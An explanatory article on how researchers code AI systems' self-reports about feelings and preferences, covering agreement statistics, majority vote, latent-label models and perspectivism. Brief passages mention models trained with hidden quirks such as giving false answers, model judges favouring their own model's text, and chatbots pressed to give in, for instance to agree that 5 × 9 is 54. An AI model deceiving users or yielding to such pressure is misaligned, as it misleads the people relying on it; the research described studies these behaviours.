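# Coder disagreement as information about ambiguous AI self-reports

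## What coding an AI self-report involves

An AI self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own states, preferences, abilities or experience. Researchers gather self-reports by asking open-ended questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models answer in ordinary prose, so researchers sort the answers into a few categories before counting them. This sorting is called coding, and social scientists have long used it on newspaper articles and interview transcripts.

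Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot "Do you have feelings?" and gets this (invented) answer:

> Something in me functions like curiosity when a problem is new. It changes what I look at and what I ask next. I can't tell whether any of it is felt.

Three coders read the answer, and each must pick "affirms", "denies" or "uncertain". One picks "affirms" because the question was about feelings and the answer names one and describes its effects. This coder takes the doubt at the end to concern only what the feeling is like from the inside. Another picks "denies", reasoning that a feeling is something felt and that "functions like curiosity" is a careful way of not claiming curiosity. The third picks "uncertain" because the last sentence is a plain admission of not knowing. All three have read the whole answer, and each can point to words that support the choice.

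In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt asked seven models "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" A language model coded each answer as 1 for a clear report of experience, or 0 for a denial or no clear report. One of the sample answers they print as denials, from Claude 4 Opus, ends "I genuinely don't know". It belongs under 0 by their rule, but "denial" is an odd label for an answer that ends in uncertainty.

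### Codes, codebooks and coders

The term "self-report" can refer to an AI system's statements about its internal states or about its behaviour. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, use it for statements about internal states and focus mainly on consciousness and desires. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use it for statements about behaviour. They train models to have a hidden quirk, such as giving false answers, then ask them to describe themselves. "I tend to say things that are not true" is a self-report in this sense.

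A code is the category that a coder assigns to an answer, and a codebook is the set of written rules for what each code means and when it applies. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models sort political texts using identical codebooks. Each codebook described the texts, defined the topic and the categories, set out classification rules and fixed the wording of the labels. For the curiosity answer, the most important rule would cover answers in which an AI claims a functional state but declines to judge whether the state is felt. Studies handle such answers differently, and a codebook may have no rule for them.

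A coder is the person or language model that applies the codebook. Researchers call a language model in this role a model coder or an LLM judge. The obvious reason to use one is the volume of text. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) uses a model to code two turns in each of 4,595 conversations, which makes over 9,000 decisions, and humans checked a random subsample. There is also some evidence that models code about as well as people. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while human judges agreed with one another in 81%. The same comparison found that model judges tend to favour text from their own model, which is a problem when the text is that model's account of itself.

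A script can code answers without a reader. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses one that searches each answer for set phrases and gives a mixed answer the code of the first rule it matches.

### From several codes to one number

A results table usually has one number per model or per condition, so researchers have to combine the coders' several codes for an answer into one before they fill in the table.

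*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* follows a fairly strict version of the usual procedure. Two model coders from different companies coded every item separately, without knowing which model had written it. A code counted only if both coders chose it or a human adjudicated (ruled on the disagreement). Another human then coded a 20% sample of 252 items as a check. Majority vote is a simpler method that gives each answer the code most coders chose. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses majority vote among three model coders to judge how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis.

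A majority vote can't settle how to code the curiosity answer, because the three coders chose three different codes. The researcher can recruit a fourth coder, ask someone to decide, or leave the answer out. Kutsyk and Zieliński left out ties when they compared their model coder with the majority view of human volunteers. This removed 18 of the 100 answers that the volunteers had coded, leaving 82. A reader interested in disagreement would want to see those 18, since they are the answers on which the volunteers were evenly divided.

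Once each answer has a single code, researchers combine the codes into a summary figure. Berg and colleagues ran each model 50 times per condition and report the percentage of runs coded 1. DeTure gives a denial one point and a hedge half a point, averages over both turns and all of a model's conversations, and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. A model that hedges at every turn therefore scores 50, the same as one that flatly denies having preferences or experience in half its conversations and engages without reservation in the other half.

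### Measuring agreement

Before merging the codes, careful researchers report how much the coders agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that two coders coded the same way. But some agreement would occur by chance. If two coders ignored the answers and each wrote "denies" 90% of the time, they would still match on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, set it out as

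$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement to expect by chance. To get $p_c$, take each code in turn, multiply the share of answers to which one coder gave it by the share to which the other did, and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. The formula in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is

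$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if chance alone had matched codes to answers. Kappa in this form handles two coders who have both coded everything. Alpha works for any number of coders and tolerates gaps, which is handy when volunteers code only part of the material. It also pools all the codes to work out chance, where kappa uses each coder's own rates.

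Now take 100 answers to "Do you have feelings?" and two coders who have only "affirms" and "denies" to choose from.

| | Coder B: "affirms" | Coder B: "denies" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: "affirms" | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Coder A: "denies" | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The coders match on 85 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is 0.13 × 0.12 for "affirms" plus 0.87 × 0.88 for "denies", or 0.781. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. Alpha pools the 200 codes, of which 25 are "affirms" and 175 are "denies". Two codes drawn at random from the pool would differ about 22% of the time, while the coders differed on 15% of answers. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. A common convention in content analysis is to discard data with an alpha below 0.667.

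Kappa is low here because "affirms" is rare. If the coders had the same 15 splits but agreed on 42 affirmations and 43 denials, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.70. Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect with two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18 because they hardly ever failed an eye. When Kowalska and colleagues hypothetically rebalanced the grades without changing the number of disagreements, kappa became 0.77. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in four of their 14 coding tasks, where raw agreement exceeded 85% but alpha stayed below 0.45. In all four, fewer than 14% of the codes were positive.

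Studies of AI self-reports often have codes that are rarely used. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience, and found that the models consistently deny being sentient. When Berg and colleagues asked their question with no preamble, six of the seven models produced no answer that the model coder counted as a report of experience. If two coders choose "denies" every time, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. Which code is rare depends on the question. DeTure's opening question asks models what writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment, and only 11.4% of answers deny having preferences. Hedges are even rarer, appearing in 65 conversations (1.4%), so a random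 check of 200 conversations would include about three.

The kappa of 0.31 in the worked example owes much to rarity, but it also reflects real disagreement about "affirms". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha because skewed codes can depress both coefficients even where coders match often. Kowalska and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each code, as twice the number of joint uses divided by all uses by either coder. At least one coder chose "affirms" for 20 answers, and both chose it for five, so agreement is 40% for "affirms", compared with 91% for "denies". The coders' poor agreement on what counts as an affirmation is a problem if the study is about affirmations.

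Coder A finds that 13% of the answers affirm feelings and coder B finds 12%, but they are mostly counting different answers. A results table would not show this disagreement.

### What a coefficient leaves out

Kappa and alpha summarize agreement across a whole set of codes, so they don't show which answers are contested, meaning coded differently by different coders. Agreement can also be very uneven even when the average is respectable. In the psychosis study, the jury of three model coders agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74 overall, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion.

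Kutsyk and Zieliński found a sharper contrast in actual self-reports. Their model coder judged whether a model's description of itself matched the quirk they had trained into it. Four humans and two AI raters then coded a sample of 173 answers, and the model coder's agreement with their majority had a kappa of 0.53. That overall figure doesn't show how much agreement varied between quirks. For a model trained to switch into French, 25 of 28 rater votes confirmed the model coder's "yes" codes. For a model trained to phrase everything as a request for cooperation, only 3 of 29 votes did. The samples are small, around seven answers per cell, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

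Even a breakdown like this doesn't show how each answer was coded or why the coders disagreed. The 15 contested answers in the worked example might all be ambiguous, like the curiosity answer, or they might be clear denials that one coder read carelessly. The counts and kappa would be the same either way. Nakamura and colleagues likewise note that a mismatch between a model coder and a human coder doesn't by itself show whether the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. To find out, a researcher needs the codes for each answer and has to read the answers.

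### Disagreement about an answer and inconsistency between answers

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different occasions. This variation is separate from coder disagreement, though the two can look alike in a summary. Berg and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash described subjective experience in 66% of its 50 runs after being prompted to focus on its own focusing. The figure would still be 66% if coders agreed about every answer, because the answers themselves differ. Conversely, a chatbot might give the curiosity answer word for word 50 times in a row, and our three coders would split every time.

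Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both model inconsistency and coder disagreement, though for moral verdicts rather than self-reports. Four models chose verdicts from a list for dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Over three runs on the same dilemma, a model's verdict varied in 4% to 13% of cases, with no coder involved. In another condition the models answered freely, and two people sorted 100 of the answers into five verdicts. They agreed on 66%, with a kappa of 0.57. When the verdicts were merged into two, agreement rose to 89% and kappa to 0.76. The sample deliberately overrepresented ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

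To study coder disagreement, a researcher holds the text fixed and varies the coder. Using models as coders complicates this slightly, because the same model may code one text differently on different runs. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* limits this variation by running its coders at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

### Repair or report

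*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows a common way of handling disagreement between coders. Two of its authors coded 359 model answers as hedged, qualified or assertive, with a kappa of 0.498. They then reread the definitions and recoded the answers, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0. The analysis uses one coder's codes, and the other's lead to the same conclusions.

The coders may have made many mistakes in the first round, since the rules put a plain declarative sentence under "qualified", which is easy to forget. Some answers may also have had two reasonable readings, one of which was dropped when the coders settled their differences. There is no record of how they did this, so we can't tell which happened. The doubt is more pressing for the curiosity answer, because a new line in the codebook could bring all three coders to the same code without changing what the chatbot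 wrote. It is therefore unclear whether a split among coders is a fault to repair or a fact about the answer to report.

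## Majority vote and the assumption of one correct code

When coders disagree, majority vote discards the minority's codes. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this the most common, fastest and cheapest way to remove disagreement from labelled data. The usual reasoning is that coders who differ from the majority have probably made a mistake. Cabitza and his co-authors object that coders can classify the same thing differently without anyone being wrong. But there is a serious argument for majority vote, which dates back more than two centuries.

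### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups choosing between two options, such as a jury deciding between "guilty" and "innocent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises. One option is correct, whatever the jurors think. Each juror picks the correct option more often than not, and all are equally good at it. Their errors are independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these premises, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger jury, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

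Take five coders who are each right about 70% of answers. The majority is correct when three, four or five of them are right:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The panel is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for any one member. Three such coders would reach 78% and nine would reach 90%. A researcher who can't find better coders can therefore get more accurate codes by hiring more coders who are equally accurate.

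The theorem applies to a choice between two options. With three codes there may be no majority, as happened with the curiosity answer, so the argument is easiest to test on a choice between "affirms" and "denies".

### Whether there is a correct code

The correct code for a self-report depends on its wording and the codebook, not on whether the report is true. "Yes, I feel joy" affirms a feeling even if the chatbot has none, so a coder who marks it "denies" has made a mistake.

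People can also create a correct code by agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem can apply to a socially constructed fact if the fact exists before the vote and doesn't depend on who votes. A codebook can supply such a fact. If a rule puts answers like the curiosity one under "uncertain", then "uncertain" is the correct code. Without such a rule, some coders may be answering a question about function and others a question about feeling. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from elections, where some voters may ask who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Jury theorems still apply in principle, but someone has to settle the question first. If coders are answering different questions, a 3–2 vote mostly shows which question more of them were answering.

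Alternatively, a researcher could define the correct code as whichever one most possible coders would choose. Then a correct code exists by definition (ties aside), but the panel becomes a small sample from a population of coders, and small samples are often wrong. Suppose 60% of all possible coders would say "affirms". A random panel of five returns "affirms" 68% of the time and "denies" 32% of the time. The probability that two separate panels reach the same majority is

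$$0.683^2 + 0.317^2 \approx 0.57$$

If 60% of coders would code an answer as "affirms" and 40% as "denies", two coders chosen at random would match 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses. A single coder's result therefore depends heavily on whom the researcher hired. The majority codes of two panels of 25 would match about 74% of the time, and those of two very large panels would almost always match. Larger panels make "affirms" a more stable result, but 40% of coders would still say "denies", and the results table would list the answer in the same way as one that nobody disputes.

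The same arithmetic applies when coders are each right 60% of the time about a question with a clear factual answer, so vote counts can't distinguish mistakes from defensible readings any better than kappa can.

### Accuracy on the hard answers

An average accuracy of 70% can hide large differences in how hard the answers are to code. Suppose 60% of the answers are easy and coders get 90% of those right, while the other 40% are hard and coders get only 40% of them right. The average is still 70%. A panel of five reaches the correct majority on 99% of the easy answers but only 32% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 72%, instead of the 84% it would reach if coders had a 70% chance of being right on every answer. A single coder would do better than the panel on the hard answers. Adding more coders lowers the overall accuracy further, toward 60%, because a very large panel would get nearly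 every easy answer right and nearly every hard one wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people who are right about most things are presumably wrong more often than not about some kinds of cases, such as confusing ones. This could plausibly happen with coders. If a chatbot writes "I wouldn't say I have no preferences", hurried coders might notice "no preferences" and choose "denies". If most of them do, the majority vote makes that misreading the official code.

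Majority vote also affects only the answers on which coders disagree, and these probably include a large share of the hard ones. Accuracy on the whole set is therefore a poor guide to how well the vote works on the contested answers.

### Shared errors

Coders who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they use the same codebook and may have had the same training. In one classical model of this, a group has an opinion leader whom the others sometimes copy. Suppose one of the five coders is the researcher who trained the other four, and each of the four adopts the researcher's reading half the time and judges independently otherwise. Every coder is still right 70% of the time, but the accuracy of the majority falls from 84% to 73%, about three percentage points better than a single coder.

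Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Coders are in a similar position because they all read the same text. If the wording of one answer in ten leads even careful readers to the wrong code, adding coders won't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. The analogy is a little loose, since jurors use evidence to judge an event they didn't see, while coders judge the text itself. But the limit applies to any wording that leads most readers to the same mistake.

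Model coders share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their majority vote was correct on 72% of items, but it would have been correct on about 94% if their errors had been independent. The "correct" label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

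### Weighting coders by their reliability

Majority vote gives a careless coder as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for medical records, where several doctors might take a history from the same patient and nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method estimates the coders' reliability and the hidden correct codes together:

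1. Guess the correct code for every answer, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each coder gives each code when "affirms" is correct and when "denies" is correct. Work out how common each correct code is too.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability for each possible code of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers settle.

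The calculation in step 3 is

$$P(z = k \mid \text{codes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $z$ is the hidden correct code, $\pi_k$ is the share of answers whose correct code is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that coder $j$ gives the code $y_j$ when $k$ is correct.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two categories, here renamed "affirms" and "denies". "Affirms" is correct for 20% of answers, and the three coders have these habits:

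| | Says "affirms" when that is correct | Says "affirms" when "denies" is correct | Code for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 75% | 40% | "affirms" |
| Coder B | 65% | 30% | "affirms" |
| Coder C | 90% | 20% | "denies" |

The weight for "affirms" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. For "denies" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives "affirms" a probability of only 11%, although two of the three coders chose it. Coders A and B often say "affirms" when they shouldn't, and coder C rarely misses a real affirmation.

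The rarity of "affirms" also lowers its probability, which would be 34% if the two codes were equally common. Self-report studies often have one very rare code, so the method will tend to move contested answers into the common one. That is sensible if the rare codes are mostly coding mistakes, but researchers looking for unusual affirmations could lose the doubtful cases they most need to examine.

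Multiplying the coders' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the correct code. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent errors would have given.

The method can also assign labels with high probability when coders are divided. Passonneau and Carpenter asked up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence to choose the dictionary sense of a word. For the verb "ask", agreement among trained annotators had reached an alpha of only 0.20, yet the method gave a single sense at least 99% probability in 83% of the sentences. Passonneau and Carpenter take such results as evidence that good labels are possible even where agreement is low.

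That confidence may be justified for word senses, but it depends on assuming that each sentence has one correct sense. Suppose 25 coders, each estimated to be right 80% of the time, split 15 to 10 in favour of "affirms", and the two codes are equally common. Each extra vote for "affirms" multiplies the odds by four, so a lead of five votes makes the odds 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. "Affirms" therefore looks almost certainly correct even if the answer really does divide readers 60–40.

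Sometimes the categories are the problem. For the verb "meet", the trained annotators chose "fill or meet a want or need" in 19% of cases where the crowd favoured "satisfy a condition or restriction". A later version of the dictionary dropped the second sense.

### Adding the difficulty of the item

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, extended this approach with a model called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. The probability that coder $i$ is right about item $j$ is

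$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the coder's skill and $1/\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty. A coder with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_j$ is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. The estimation alternates between correct labels and the other quantities, much as in Dawid and Skene's method.

GLAD performs well in tests where the correct labels are known. In a simulation with easy and hard images, it mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also had crowdworkers sort photographs of smiles into genuine and social ones, which differ in whether a muscle around the eye is active. GLAD matched the labels of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote.

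GLAD's difficulty estimate for each answer might help a researcher decide what to reread, but it is based on the assumption that every answer has one correct code. Whitehill and colleagues define a "very ambiguous" image as one that even the best labeller has only a 50% chance of labelling correctly, so the image still has a correct label, however hard it is to find. If a self-report's wording supports two codes equally well, it has no single correct code for GLAD to find.

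Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the assumption of one correct code as an equation in which each observed label is the item's true label plus error. The error can come from the item, the annotator or the occasion. In one example, the true label for the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is "false", so an annotator who marks it "unverifiable" is in error. Yet they describe the claim as ambiguous, with more than one justifiable interpretation. They also develop a version of the equation in which the true label can differ between annotators, which suits ambiguous items better.

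### Adjudication

Adjudication, whether by discussion or by one person's ruling, can use information that a vote ignores. The adjudicator can reread the answer, consult the codebook and ask the coders for their reasons, so one coder who noticed a double negative can persuade four who missed it. But the adjudicator may also impose a preferred reading on an answer that can be read in two ways.

Parikh (2026) is unusually frank about the problem in *Conduct Under Pressure*, which studies conduct rather than self-reports. Parikh put 60 language models through scripted conversations in which a user pushes for something the model should refuse, such as agreement that 5 × 9 is 54. Six model coders read every transcript and recorded whether the model held its position or gave in. They used 17 further codes for how it did so, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. A code counted if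 at least three coders marked it.

Parikh and two student assistants also coded 50 transcripts separately, with an alpha of 0.46. Parikh then ruled on the places where the human and model coders differed, accepting 113 disputed marks and rejecting 73. After Parikh revised all three sets of human codes to reflect these rulings, alpha among them rose to 0.79. In Parikh's words, the new figure "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings".

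The rulings also relied heavily on the model coders, since all but one of the 113 accepted marks had been proposed by at least three of them. Parikh's revised codes then matched the model majority at 0.83, a figure Parikh calls partly circular. Parikh also tested whether a model coder could represent the human group better than one of its members could. Four of the six model coders passed against the original human codes, but none passed against the adjudicated ones.

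Even so, some of the rulings seem to have corrected real mistakes. Parikh had revised the first set before one of the students began coding, and that student never saw the model coders' marks. Parikh's agreement with that student rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on whether the AI had named the user's feelings, and from 0.26 to 0.80 on whether it had warned the user. In ten transcripts from Anthropic's models, Parikh had originally marked the AI as naming the user's feelings in only three, while each student had marked it in nine and the model coders in all ten. Parikh had probably overlooked it. Because the student had no part in the rulings, this comparison is an independent check on them, which the alpha of 0.79 is not.

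### Where one code is enough

Many self-reports are clear. When a chatbot writes "No, I am not conscious", coders will realistically disagree only by mistake, and majority vote is very good at removing such mistakes. If five coders each miscode one answer in 20, independently of one another, they will produce a wrong majority on about one answer in 860. Researchers rarely need a more elaborate method for such answers, and keeping each stray code as a "perspective" would only add noise.

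More sophisticated methods may not beat a simple vote either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained a program to choose among plain majority vote, a 75% supermajority and two rules designed to allow for shared errors. They tested it on eight collections of factuality judgments, using 100 human-labelled examples from each to guide the choice. The program chose plain majority vote every time, although the paper also shows that model coders' errors overlap considerably. Because these were judgments about facts, most items probably had a correct label.

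Some decisions also require a single code. For example, a researcher who plans follow-up interviews only with models that affirm having preferences has to include or exclude each model. Majority vote is also appealing because, with two codes, it is the only rule that treats all coders alike, treats both codes alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. This is a strong argument for majority vote in an election, where voters have a claim to equal influence, but a weaker one in coding, because coders usually have no stake in the result.

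A researcher who needs one decision still has to choose a threshold. If wrongly excluding a model would be worse than conducting an unnecessary interview, two "affirms" codes out of five might be enough to include it. The researcher can apply that rule and still keep all five codes in the data, so others can check whether a different rule would have changed the result.

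## Perspectivism: reasons to keep every coder's answer

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep and use each coder's labels instead of merging them into a single label. It comes from natural language processing (NLP), where people label large collections of text so that programs can learn to handle human language. Most of the literature on perspectivism concerns material such as hate speech, jokes and medical sentences, so it isn't obvious how much applies to what an AI system writes about itself.

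### From one truth to human label variation

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked the assumption that every example has one correct label. They had asked crowdworkers and medical experts which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence reports that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators disagreed about whether this sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus. A careful reader can infer it, since the shortage wouldn't otherwise matter, but the sentence never states it. Annotators agreed completely about another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information about how clearly a sentence expresses a relation.

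Their method, which they call crowd truth, keeps the count of labels for each sentence and turns it into a clarity score. If $n_k$ is the number of coders who chose code $k$, the score is

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}}$$

An AI self-report that all 15 coders code as "denies" would score 1. A 9–6 split would score 0.83, and a 5–5–5 split would score 0.58, the lowest possible with three codes. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of labels settled, far more coders than most self-report studies use.

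A low score can come from the sentence, the categories or the worker, according to Aroyo and Welty, and the score alone doesn't show which. For example, some of their medical experts found a causal relation in a sentence that only mentions a "relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, because they knew that one causes the other. Crowdworkers, who mostly didn't know this, read the sentence more literally. An AI researcher who codes self-reports could make the same mistake as the experts by coding what they believe about the model.

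Aroyo and Welty still label a worker as low quality if that worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agrees with anyone else. They set the unclear sentences aside before making this check. Their broader claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, goes well beyond the evidence. Their method doesn't depend on that claim, because a sentence about antibiotics can be ambiguous even if the facts about antibiotics are definite.

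Basile, Cabitza and colleagues named the approach "data perspectivism" in 2021 and argued that it also suits tasks that look objective, such as medical diagnosis. In the 2023 version of their paper, Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. The majority diagnosis was treated as the official one, but no radiologist matched it in more than 89% of cases.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the now-common term "human label variation" for cases where annotators choose different labels and each is defensible. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Slips of attention count as errors, not variation. In one of Plank's examples, which is close to a self-report, a person asked whether everything is okay replies, "I'm just mad at my agent". A coder who had to record this as yes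 or no could defend either answer, since the speaker is angry but "just" suggests that nothing serious is wrong.

Plank uses the broad term "human label variation" for ambiguous items, unsure annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the sources of disagreement more finely, into the data, the task and the annotators, and include plain mistakes. They cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. At least some of that inconsistency is presumably noise, which is a reason for caution about the more sweeping claims in this literature. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), for instance, introduce a systematic review of annotation research by charging that the whole "ground truth" paradigm rests on a "positivistic fallacy".

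### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivists differ over how to use the individual labels. In weak perspectivism, as Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) define it in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, researchers collect and analyse them. In strong perspectivism, researchers also use the labels to train or evaluate programs. For example, they might train a program to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label.

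Cabitza and colleagues originally called a project weakly perspectivist if it gathered several people's judgments, even if it then settled on one answer by majority vote. That definition would cover nearly every study that uses more than one coder, so the later one is more useful.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the difference. Three model coders checked 4,800 chatbot messages for 13 human-like behaviours, and each rated every message three times per behaviour, for a total of 561,600 ratings. The study took each model coder's most frequent rating and counted a behaviour as present if at least two of the three found it. Suppose one model coder answers "present" all three times and the other two answer "present" once each. Five of the nine ratings are then "present", but the result is "absent". A weak perspectivist would publish all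 nine ratings and look into cases like this one.

Strong perspectivism needs some adapting for self-reports, because researchers usually code them to describe a model rather than train one. The nearest equivalent is to keep the individual codes in the analysis and results, or to test a model used as a coder against the whole spread of human codes.

### Three reasons to keep the labels

One reason to keep every label is that the text may have several readings. If that explains why coders split over the curiosity answer, the split is evidence about what the chatbot wrote, and a table that lists the answer as "affirms" misdescribes it. The split wouldn't show that the chatbot has feelings, or even that it is unsure whether it has them. An answer that reads "I don't know whether I have feelings" expresses doubt clearly, so coders should easily agree on "uncertain".

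Another reason is that coders bring different values and backgrounds to the same text. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Researchers can detect such a pattern in individual labels but not in merged ones, though they learn mainly about the annotators from it.

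Readers of AI text differ in this way too. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 adults in South Korea to rate how conscious the AI seemed in 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The researchers scored each passage for eight features, such as emotionality and knowledge, and tested which ones predicted each person's ratings. The features helped predict the ratings of 82 of the 123 people. A cluster analysis produced seven groups. One responded mainly to expressions of emotion, another to self-reflection, and another gave lower ratings to passages heavy on factual knowledge. People who knew more about language models also tended to think AI consciousness more likely overall, with a correlation of 0.34.

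These are differences in how conscious the AI seemed to each reader. Readers didn't have to code what the passages claim, and a reader could see that a passage claims joy and still give it the lowest rating for consciousness. If such impressions affected the coding of self-reports, the researcher would want to know, but the resulting disagreements would still be a poor guide to which answers are ambiguous.

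Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue on moral grounds in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that diversity of view is worth preserving for its own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for "end in itself"). They are writing about preference data, which records people's choices between chatbot responses and is used by developers to train models. They cite an analysis of two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Annotators may weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. If a developer merges their choices, one group's values can shape a product that everyone uses.

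That is a good argument about preference data, but it has little force for most self-reports. A coder who reads "I have no preferences" as a denial isn't expressing a value, and loses nothing if other coders outvote them. The argument applies better to writing the codebook. People hold considered, opposing views on whether "functions like curiosity" should count as a feeling, and a researcher who has to choose one rule could record the objections to it. Xu and colleagues make a similar suggestion, citing courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents. The comparison is helpful, but the benefits they name, accountability and better legal reasoning later on, are practical. They would justify keeping dissents even for someone who places no intrinsic value on diversity.

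### An offensive joke and a denial of preferences

Perspectivism works well for judging whether a joke is offensive. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, analysed about 202,000 ratings of 10,000 short texts by 1,821 annotators in the United States. Annotators were first asked to judge whether a text was meant to be humorous, looking for signs such as a pun or punchline and ignoring whether they found it funny. If they judged it humorous, they also rated how offensive it was in general and how much it hurt them, either personally or on someone else's behalf.

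Men and women recognised jokes about equally well. On a set of 2,000 known jokes, 3.8% of men's judgments and 3.7% of women's were "not humorous". Individuals still differed, and for about a quarter of the jokes at least one woman chose "not humorous". Men and women differed much more on offence. Women chose high ratings more often than men, and the gap was wider for personal offence than for offence in general. In one joke, "blind" turns out to be a verb in "I help blind kids". Its average rating for general offence was 2.2 among women and 0.17 among men.

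If one annotator reports that a joke hurt them and another reports that it didn't, both can be right, because each is the authority on their own reaction. The question was about individual reactions, so a majority vote would answer a different one. To rate general offence, however, annotators also had to judge whether a joke would offend many people, and they could be wrong about that.

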